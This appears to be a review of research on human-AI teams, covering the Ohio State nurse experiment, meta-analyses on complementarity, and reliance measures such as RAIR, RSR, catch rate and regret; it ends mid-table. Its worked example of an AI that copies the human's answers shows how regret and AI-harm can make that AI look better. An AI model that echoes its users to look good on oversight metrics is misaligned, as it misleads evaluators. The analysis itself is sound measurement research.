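An AI can also make people worse at cases they would handle well alone. Morey, Rayo and Woods, three engineers at Ohio State University, published an experiment on a system that predicts medical emergencies in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They describe it in a later essay, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, so the results mostly concern people still in training.

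Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases, seeing the patient's data with no AI help, with the AI's predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not.

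Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The decline can exceed 100% presumably because the score can fall below zero, which means that participants worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

The AI struggled with some cases that participants found easy without it. Their errors overlapped little, which gives a high ceiling in the 100-case example. But when participants saw a misleading prediction on one of these cases, they tended to misjudge it too. Morey and colleagues report that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. They suggest that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and don't attribute the misjudgements to laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

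Adding the notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". This is closer to automation bias than the physicians' behaviour was, because the contrary evidence was on the same screen.

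An average over all cases could easily hide this harm. Suppose the AI's predictions were strongly misleading on one case in ten and strongly correct on the rest. If performance rose by 60% on the good cases and fell by 108% on the bad ones (the midpoints of the two ranges), average performance would still rise by about 43%. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people with the AI separately on cases where it does well, moderately and badly.

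### Attempts to make people more selective

Warnings can make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they often make people less likely to follow right advice too. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 400 online workers. Each worker answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After answering alone, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the logic advice was deliberately wrong.

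One group saw the advice as GPT-4o had written it. A second saw the advice with a reminder at the end to verify the information. A third saw it with the words the model was least certain about highlighted. A fourth saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The last column of the table shows the share of correct advice that participants followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means they couldn't tell correct advice from wrong advice. The figures cover logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

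| Group | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

People given ordinary advice followed 66% of the correct advice and 56% of the wrong advice, so they were barely selective. Highlighting and implicit answers clearly helped people reject wrong advice. They also seem to have made people follow less of the correct advice, though this could be due to chance. The overall switch fraction fell from roughly 60% to about 45% in these two groups. A researcher who looked only at that fall might conclude that the interventions had eliminated over-reliance.

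Only the simple reminder detectably improved the ratio. This was one of 36 comparisons with the ordinary advice, so the improvement may be due to chance, and it didn't recur in the estimation task. None of the interventions detectably changed accuracy on the logic questions.

Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the AI's advice to 46.1% after it. This was slightly below the 50% participants would have scored by following the AI every time, and well below the 62.1% they would have scored by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. They also became more confident after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers needed checking.

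The jar estimates required a different measure, because people can move part of the way towards a number. Weight of advice is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the AI's, so 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The share of trials that counted as reliance depended on the threshold: 80% for any noticeable movement towards the advice, 61% for moving more than halfway, and 33% for adopting the advice almost completely. Participants' average error hardly changed, at 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. Choosing whichever estimate was closer to the truth would have reduced it to 29.0%.

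### When following the AI is the best policy

On yes/no questions, overriding an AI improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. A person should therefore follow the AI every time if they are less accurate than it, make errors independently of it, and have only their own answer to suggest when it is wrong, like the AI that did best by adopting a more accurate specialist's answers.

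As AI systems improve, it becomes harder for people to get most of their overrides right. In a separate test by Chanda and colleagues, a version of CORA running on GPT-5 was right on 93.0% of 2,207 dermatology questions. If a physician was right 71% of the time and made errors independently of CORA, the physician would be right in only about 16% of the cases where exactly one of them was right. On questions with several options, an override is even less likely to help, because the person must also choose the right alternative.

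*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the better of two fixed policies, always following the human or always following the AI, as a baseline. Neither policy requires judgement about individual cases, so a person has to beat both to show that such judgement is useful. None of the Singapore consultants, Chanda's physicians or the logic-test participants beat the AI alone.

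A person can improve on an excellent AI by overriding it rarely, and mostly when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer who corrects five of its ten errors and wrongly overrides two right answers raises accuracy to 93%. A reviewer who overrides seven cases at random lowers it to about 84%. Both reviewers agree with the AI on 93% of cases. By the limits given earlier, anyone who follows this AI on less than 80% of cases will certainly do worse than the AI alone, so a good reviewer and someone who approves everything will both have high agreement rates.

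The rule of always following the AI also treats all errors as equally bad. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as checking on a stable patient, a nurse should check whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. The nurse would then reasonably override many "no emergency" predictions that turn out to be right. This would lower both agreement and accuracy but prevent more serious harm.

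When following the AI is the best policy, people contribute most by supplying information the AI lacks, such as what a nurse notices at the bedside. They can also watch for the few errors obvious enough to justify an override. Peng and colleagues allow this division of labour as an exception to their theorem. A reviewer who has no extra information and can't recognise the AI's errors delays the decision without making it more accurate.

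## Do human-AI teams outperform the better of the two alone?

On average, human-AI teams do not outperform the better of the human or the AI alone, although they do outperform people working alone. Whether a team counts as a success therefore depends on the baseline researchers compare it with.

Physicians using CORA performed 11.8 percentage points better than physicians working alone, which is augmentation. They still performed 4.9 points worse than CORA alone, the better of the two, so the team did not achieve complementarity.

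Comparing the team with the human alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out acting on an AI's answer without a person, because the only choice then is whether that person should have the AI's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) accepts this but argues that most people who discuss the potential of human-AI teams expect them to outperform both the human and the AI. Otherwise, it would be simpler to use the better one alone.

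A stricter baseline is the ceiling, the accuracy a team would reach by always choosing the better of the human's and the AI's answers. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) extends it to numerical forecasts by taking the smaller of the two errors on each case. The ceiling is a good measure of how much accuracy a team missed, but a poor test of success, because even a team that always chose correctly would only match it.

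### Hedges' g

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, and these rarely measure performance in the same way. One may count correct diagnoses, while another grades essays or times a task. Vaccaro and colleagues put them on one scale with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{M_{\text{team}} - M_{\text{baseline}}}{S}$$

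Here $M_{\text{team}}$ and $M_{\text{baseline}}$ are the two averages and $S$ is the pooled standard deviation. $J$ is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples exaggerating the difference. With 20 people in each of two groups, $J$ is 0.98.

Suppose people alone average 70 points on a test, people with AI average 75, and the standard deviation is 10. Then g is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. If the standard deviation were 20, the same five points would give a g of about 0.25. Converting g into percentage points therefore requires knowing the standard deviation.

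### The 2024 meta-analysis

The first of two meta-analyses by the same team covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which did not use generative AI. These yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several groups or performance measures. On average, human-AI teams outperformed humans alone by an effect size of 0.64, but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23.

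The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The team beat both, with an average g of 0.46, when people alone outperformed the AI alone, but fell short of the AI by a g of 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

One of the included studies used the same design for several tasks. At classifying bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

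The results also depended on the kind of task. Teams fell short of the better member by 0.27 on decisions between fixed options, but exceeded it by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating open-ended content. That gain could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer had no detectable effect.

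These averages are probably slightly too pessimistic about teams, because the analysts identify the better party from the same experiment in which they measure the team. If the person and the AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher by chance becomes the baseline, which inflates the score the team has to beat. The bias is smaller when one is much better than the other.

### The 2026 update on generative AI

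Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. This time AI agents did most of the work, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and they rerun the analysis as new studies appear. The October 26, 2026 run narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team compared with humans alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
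| Effect sizes in that comparison | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes in that comparison | 370 | 171 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Those in the third row overlap considerably, so the lower figure is not good evidence that teams have become worse. That figure also moves closer to zero, to −0.20, without eight experiments that the analysts flagged as outliers. But the pattern is the same in two almost entirely separate sets of studies, so it is hard to attribute it only to older AI.

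The number of effect sizes falls from 1,955 to 171 because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The other 397 could show whether AI helped people, but not whether people working with AI did better than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, which are study features associated with larger or smaller effects. AI helped people more when it performed better alone than they did. This advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, where AI alone performed much better than people. On creation tasks, the two performed about equally well alone.

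Teams did better against both baselines when the human and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. Explanations made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis. In the newer analysis they were associated with more augmentation, though people may have just followed a stronger AI more often.

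These moderator results are tentative. The analysts tested each feature separately, although features overlap across studies, and did not correct for the number of tests. The link between divided labour and outperforming both the human and the AI alone has a p-value of 0.031. A standard correction for even two tests would require a p-value below 0.025.

The averages also cover very different situations. For both baselines, more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so neither average shows how a particular hospital or company would fare. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, and because peer review takes time, many of the AI systems are probably well behind current ones. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over humans alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

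Automated extraction adds another source of error. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, then had a model from a different company check another 30. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, where the disagreements arose because it couldn't open the text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its 30 papers. Even if it missed nothing, the sample is so small that up to about one paper in ten overall could still contain errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that two AI models can agree and both be wrong, because models from different companies can make similar errors.

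### Teams with little chance to learn

In the typical experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis, people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined its 74 papers and found that participants usually had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten of the papers included groups that were told the correct answer after each case.

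Teams without this feedback fell short of the better member by 0.17, while teams with it exceeded the better member by 0.12. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with teams falling short by 0.31 without feedback and exceeding the better member by 0.30 with it, perhaps because feedback taught people which explanations to believe.

The gain is based on 24 effect sizes and could also be due to chance. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, because people who got it after every trial could outperform their AI in the moving-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers.

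### Combining answers given separately

In nearly all the teams in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the decision. Researchers can instead have the person and the AI answer without seeing each other's answers, then combine the two by a fixed rule. This method produces considerably better results.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people label distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears and ovens. Five image-recognition networks labelled the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. This comparison is demanding because a mixed pair has to beat other pairs as well as its individual members.

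Pairs of a person and a network often outperformed the better of the two alone. The model estimated that the correlation between two members' leanings towards each label was about 0.4 for a person and a network, and about 0.7 for two people or two networks. This correlation is between underlying confidence scores rather than errors, but it limits a pair in a similar way. A network that was less accurate than people could therefore help a person more than another person could.

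However, mixed pairs did better only if the person and the network were about equally accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be larger when the correlation between them was lower. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent of human judgement as possible.

Confidence ratings also improved accuracy. On the most distorted photographs, a human-AI pair was right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the two labels, and 72.2% when it also used each party's confidence rating.

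*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to open-ended questions. The study used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases with known answers. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

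To combine the lists, they first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and then heart failure, while a model of equal weight lists a lung clot and then pneumonia. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points, the clot 1 and heart failure 0.5, so pneumonia ranks first in the combined list.

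One doctor combined with one model was more accurate than either alone, although four of the five models outperformed the average doctor. Larger mixed groups were more accurate still and beat groups of only doctors or only models. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped a little.

### Why differing errors helped

The doctors and the models often missed different cases. Individual doctors failed to list the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the AI listed it in 31% to 51% of those, depending on the model. Doctors listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed.

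The doctor and the most accurate model could complement each other even though their errors were not independent. The model missed the right diagnosis in 34% of cases. If its errors had been independent of the doctor's, both would have missed it in about 17%. The published figures imply about 24%, so some cases were hard for both. In the other 76%, at least one of them listed the right diagnosis, compared with 66% for the model alone.

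*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, describes the errors as cancelling each other out. More exactly, the wrong diagnoses were spread across different disorders, while the right ones accumulated on the same answer. The researchers used a medical vocabulary of more than 83,000 disorders, so two parties who err independently will rarely name the same wrong one.

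When neither the human nor the AI has seen the other's answer, agreement is much more informative on questions with many possible answers than on yes/no questions. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right on 60% of cases, with independent errors. On yes/no questions, they are both right in 36 cases out of 100 and both wrong in 16, so a matching answer is right 69% of the time. If there are many possible diagnoses, and they name the same wrong one in only a tenth of those 16 cases, a matching answer is right 96% of the time. If the AI copies the doctor, a matching answer is right 60% of the time on either kind of question.

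The models in the study agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong. A second model was therefore a less independent check on the first than a doctor was.

Zöller and colleagues warn that the gains they found are probably an upper limit for ordinary practice. The platform's editors may choose cases for their educational value, which would leave out many routine ones. The groups were also simulated from recorded answers, so no doctor saw a combined list, and nobody knows whether doctors would have followed it.

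People can improve a team's decisions even when the models are more accurate than they are. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested experts and three Llama 2 models on choosing which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract reported the real result. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models. The study combined their answers by giving more weight to confident ones, and without that weighting the benefit was no longer reliable.

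Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models available because a human may add nothing to a vastly better model. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so humans may already add nothing to current models on this test.

### Advice compared with a tiebreaker

Comparing the two literatures directly would be unfair because the tasks and the people differ. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two arrangements within ten data sets, including ones on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, fake reviews and predictions of rearrest. In the first, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI answered separately. If they agreed, their answer stood, and if not, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. The researchers simulated the second arrangement from answers that people had given without help.

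The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The two arrangements handled disagreements very differently:

| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Person who saw the advice was right | Tiebreaker was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their own answers. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often than not. Overall, they settled about 52% of disagreements correctly, compared with about 62% for the tiebreakers.

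These habits can explain part of the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. Suppose people always adopted 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, and their errors were independent of the AI's. On the fake hotel reviews, their accuracy would rise from 55% to about 63%, still ten points below the AI's. On the bird photographs, where the person was the better member, it would stay at about 81%. Rejecting most advice therefore hurts a team much more when the AI is the stronger member. But the real participants reached 90% on the birds, so they must also have been good at telling right advice from wrong, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggested.

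The 4.45-point difference cannot be credited to independence alone, because the tiebreaker arrangement also used more labour. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set, while the people who received advice worked alone. A fairer test would give both arrangements the same number of people. The researchers suggest saving senior experts for the tiebreaks, which would make the extra labour more productive but not remove it.

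The tiebreakers did not clearly improve on the AI either. By the averages in the table, always siding with the AI would also have settled about 62% of disagreements correctly. Berger and colleagues report that the tiebreaker narrowed the gap where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, and extended the lead where they did better. The method also depends on competent people. On one set of hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time, it did worse than three of the seven versions of advice with explanations.

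### How much a successful team can agree

Both meta-analyses pool measures of performance, and neither records how often people and AI agreed. But a team that always adopts the AI's answer performs exactly as well as the AI, so a team that outperforms both the human and the AI alone must sometimes reject the AI's answer.

On the bird photographs, the team was 17 points more accurate than the AI, so its final answers could have matched the AI's on at most 83% of the photographs. On the hotel reviews, the team was four points less accurate than the AI and could have agreed with it on as many as 96% of the reviews. Ranking the two teams by agreement might well have put them in the wrong order.

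The meta-analyses do contain an argument for more agreement. Where the AI was stronger than the person, the average team would have done better by always following the AI. This would have raised the team's result relative to its better member from −0.54 to zero, but no higher, and the person's judgement would have contributed nothing.

If the AI instead always agrees because it copies the person, even that gain is lost, and nobody would ever call on the second person in the tiebreaker arrangement.

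### Is beating the better member too narrow a test?

In a philosophical objection to complementarity as a gold standard, *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (January 2026) point out that it measures only relative accuracy. A team that is right 60% of the time passes if its members score 55% and 58% alone, while one that is right 98% of the time fails if its AI scores 99% alone. If the AI is perfect, no team can pass, even if the person always defers to it and is therefore always right.

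They also object that complementarity can be established only once the correct answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about today's patient. An average gain may also conceal losses for some groups of patients, and a yes/no verdict doesn't show how large the gain was or how much time and effort it took. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree, and working together makes them only slightly more accurate. Each extra round of review takes scarce time and must be defensible in court, so the small gain may not justify delaying other cases.

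Ferrario and colleagues would instead treat a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team's way of working is reliable, alongside proper validation, training, and monitoring after each software update. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement.

This is a good argument against requiring complementarity, but a weak one against measuring it. With the perfect AI, only a test of the AI alone would reveal that the person adds no accuracy. A hospital might still want that person there to take responsibility or to notice when the AI is used outside its intended purpose, but it would know that it was paying for those things rather than for accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues keep the comparison themselves, since their proposed measure of efficiency takes the team's gain over its better member and subtracts the cost of achieving it.

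The two sides also disagree less than they first appear to. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that a person may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average, if the person prevents rare but very serious errors. They recommend scoring teams by both how often they make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

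## Which measures credit the AI for catching human errors?

A team's accuracy shows how much a person gained from working with an AI, but not how many of the person's errors the AI caught or how many new ones its advice caused. To separate these effects, researchers need the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the correct answer for each case.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

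Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the two measures that Chanda and colleagues used for their physicians, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where only the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{cases where only the human was right}}$$

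Like the switch fraction, both measures leave out cases where the AI confirmed the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an AI that talks a doctor into a wrong diagnosis and one that agrees with a doctor who was already wrong.

In the 100-case example without copying, suppose the human switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 16 cases where only the AI is right and in 4 of the 16 where only the human is right. RAIR is then 12/16, or 75%. RSR is also 75%, because the human keeps the right answer in 12 of the 16 cases where only the human is right. The table compares this selective human with one who never switches and one who always does.

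| Human's behaviour | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Final agreement with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never switches | 0% | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Switches selectively | 75% | 75% | 88% | 84% |
| Always switches | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two measures need to be read together, because random switching can produce a high score on either one. A person who switched at random in 40% of disagreements would average a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 60%, and one who switched at random in 90% would average 90% and 10%. The two scores add up to 100% on average at any rate of random switching, so only the excess over 100% reflects an ability to tell good advice from bad. The selective human's total is 150%.

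Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right half the time. Participants who saw only its verdict had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. When the advice contradicted them, these participants followed 30% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice, so they were mostly ignoring it, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

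Other participants also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. Their RAIR was 38.9% and their RSR 69.5%, which add up to about 108%. The rise in RAIR was borderline (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR could easily be due to chance. The explanations may have made people slightly more selective.

Other kinds of explanation seem to shift the balance between the two measures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples alongside the AI's advice had a higher RAIR than people who saw which features had influenced the advice, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. An evaluation that reported only RAIR would have missed the lower RSR.

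A single combined score can also hide whether people can tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people make this distinction.

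### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

RAIR and RSR measure how well a person handles disagreements with the AI, but not how many useful disagreements the AI provides. Suppose the AI copies the human's answer on half the cases, and the human's skill at choosing stays the same. The AI alone is now right on eight cases, and the human switches to its answer on six of them. The human alone is right on another eight, and keeps the right answer on six. RAIR and RSR are still 75%, but final accuracy has fallen from 88% to 84%, and final agreement has risen from 84% to 92%. If the AI copied every answer, there would be no disagreements, and neither RAIR nor RSR could be calculated.

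The catch rate does reveal the loss, falling from 80% to 40%, because its denominator includes every human error, whether or not the AI disagreed:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{cases where only the AI was right}}{\text{all human errors}}$$

A high catch rate is not enough to make an AI useful, however. On yes/no questions, an AI that contradicted the human every time would catch every error. It would also be wrong whenever the human was right, which is why the catch rate needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate:

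$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{cases where only the human was right}}{\text{all right human answers}}$$

Copying on half the cases also halves the false-alarm rate, from 20% to 10%. On yes/no questions, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate gives a simple summary. The difference is 60 points without copying and 30 points when the AI copies on half the cases. It is zero for an AI that always copies or always objects.

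The two rates describe what the AI offers, while RAIR and RSR describe what the person does with it. If $h$ is the human's accuracy alone, and people keep any answer that the AI confirms, the four combine as follows:

$$\text{final accuracy} = h + (1-h)\times\text{catch rate}\times\text{RAIR} - h\times\text{false-alarm rate}\times(1-\text{RSR})$$

Without copying, this is 80% + 12% − 4% = 88%, and with copying on half the cases, it is 80% + 6% − 2% = 84%. RAIR can therefore stay the same even when the AI corrects half as many errors.

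In the published counts for the physicians who used CORA, the AI's catch rate was 80% (171/215) and its false-alarm rate was 9% (48/521). Given the physicians' RAIR of 64% and RSR of 65%, the formula predicts a final accuracy of 83.4%, slightly above the actual 82.6%. The difference implies that a few physicians changed right answers that CORA had confirmed, which the formula rules out. The physicians had more to gain from handling the advice better than from a higher catch rate. They would have corrected another 61 answers with a RAIR of 100%, but only about 28 more with a perfect catch rate and a RAIR of 64%.

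The catch rate depends on whose errors the AI has to catch. In the Stockholm study of head scans, the anonymous program caught 13% of the bleeds that the on-call radiologist had missed, and Aidoc's caught 71%. A hospital with different radiologists would probably get different figures from the same two programs.

### Help, harm and regret

Counts of help and harm are easier to explain to a hospital or a company than rates with different denominators. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, includes them in a set of measures for judging whether people are ready to work with an AI. Each is a share of all cases:

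- AI-help: the human was wrong at first and right in the end.
- AI-harm: the human was right at first and wrong in the end.
- Missed help: the human was wrong, the AI was right, and the human did not adopt its answer.
- Correct ignore: the human was right, the AI was wrong, and the human did not adopt its answer.

Help minus harm equals the change in the person's accuracy. In the 100-case example without copying, the selective human has 12 cases of help and 4 of harm, a net gain of 8 correct answers. Someone who always switches has 16 of each, so their accuracy doesn't change.

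Lee's formula for AI-help does not account for whether the AI was right, so it credits the AI even when a doctor spots their own mistake on a second look and the AI makes the same mistake. Counting only cases where the AI gave the right answer would fix this, though the doctor might still have corrected some of the remaining mistakes without advice.

Lee also uses regret, the ceiling minus the team's accuracy, to measure how many errors the team could have avoided by choosing correctly between the two answers. The table shows how these measures change with copying if the human remains equally selective.

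| Measure | No copying | Copying on half the cases | Copying on every case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final agreement | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Final accuracy | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| RAIR and RSR | 75% | 75% | Undefined |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| AI-help | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| AI-harm | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Regret | 8% | 4% | 0% |

Regret falls as the AI gets less useful. It reaches zero when the AI copies every human answer, because there is no longer a better answer to choose. Low regret is therefore a good sign only if the ceiling, the accuracy reached by always choosing the better answer, is high. AI-harm has a similar weakness, so a safety team that tracked only harm would count the copying as an improvement.

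Another of Lee's measures, the reliance slope, is how often people's final answers match the AI when it is right, minus how often they match when it is wrong. Lee treats a higher slope as better calibration. The selective human matches the AI on 76 of the 80 cases it gets right and 8 of the 20 it gets wrong, for a slope of 95% − 40% = 55 points. But a human who never looks at the advice matches the AI on 80% of the cases it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, for a slope of 60 points. This person scores higher because the slope includes cases where the two would have agreed anyway. Limiting the slope to initial disagreements corrects this and gives RAIR + RSR − 100%, which is 50 points for the selective human and zero for the one who ignores the AI.

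Organisations can calculate most of Lee's measures from ordinary logs, if the logs record the person's first answer. Where ground truth is late or expensive, Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or using substitutes such as the number of disagreements. Checking a sample is much safer, because the number of disagreements falls when the AI copies the person's answers. Lee presents the measures as a starting point and has not yet tested them on data.

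### What researchers report

Researchers have not settled on a common set of measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report over-reliance, ten report RAIR and nine report RSR. Under-reliance, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction each appear in eight studies. Five studies, including the one by He and colleagues, report accuracy on cases where the human and the AI initially disagreed.

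The same word can also refer to different calculations. In the 100-case example without copying, the selective human gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in four cases. Depending on the definition, that human's over-reliance could be any of these figures:

| Definition of over-reliance | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful switches as a share of all cases | 4/100 | 4% |
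| Harmful switches as a share of initial disagreements | 4/32 | 12.5% |
| Harmful switches as a share of cases where only the human was right | 4/16 | 25% |
| Final answers that match wrong advice, as a share of all wrong advice | 8/20 | 40% |

Raees and Papangelis give the 12.5% version in their list of formulas, but they also describe a "traditional" view that counts any final answer matching wrong advice as over-reliance. Under this view, four cases in which the human had already made the same mistake also count. Ten of the 22 studies follow it, so comparing over-reliance between papers is risky unless both publish the underlying counts.

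None of the ten formulas in the review measures how often the AI is right when the human is wrong. Yet in 20 of the 22 studies, people answered before seeing the AI's advice. If those studies also recorded the correct answers and the AI's answers, researchers could calculate this rate from the same data.

Such figures would not always apply to AI systems in use. Seven of the studies simulated the AI, so the researchers could decide how often it was right. Twenty recruited online workers or other non-specialists. Schemmer and colleagues used a real model, but their choice of reviews still determined how many human errors it could catch. Raees and Papangelis note that most measures assume a fixed correct answer, which generated text often lacks.

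### Complementarity potential

Catching errors can also mean a person correcting a more accurate AI. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, therefore start with the errors of whichever party is more accurate alone. They call the total the complementarity potential, because it is the most that working together could remove. They divide it into two parts:

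$$\text{potential} = \underbrace{\text{errors the other party gets right}}_{\text{inherent}} + \underbrace{\text{errors both parties make}}_{\text{collaborative}}$$

In one example, an AI is wrong on 13 of 25 cases and a human on 15, including five that both get wrong. The potential for improvement is the 13 errors of the AI, the more accurate of the two. Eight of these are inherent potential, because the human gets them right, and five are collaborative potential, because both get them wrong. If the team makes nine errors, it gains four cases over the AI alone.

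A human and an AI can sometimes solve a case together that neither solved alone. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a patient with a benign tumour, which a radiologist diagnoses as malignant, while an AI finds no cancer. After comparing their reasons, they might reach the right diagnosis. The catch rate gives the AI no credit here because its own answer was wrong, even though its objection might have prompted the radiologist to look again.

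In the 100-case example, the potential is 20 at every copying rate, because each party still makes 20 errors. Copying changes how the potential splits, from 16 inherent and 4 collaborative without copying to 8 and 12 with copying on half the cases. The total alone therefore doesn't reveal the copying. The collaborative part is also much harder to achieve, since someone has to reject an answer that both parties gave.

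Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of overlap with 144 people who labelled distorted photographs, first alone and then with one of two AIs. Both AIs were wrong on 4 of the 15 photographs. The researchers had trained one of them in the usual way and the other to do well on images that people find difficult. The published averages allow a calculation of several other measures:

| | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
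| --- | --- | --- |
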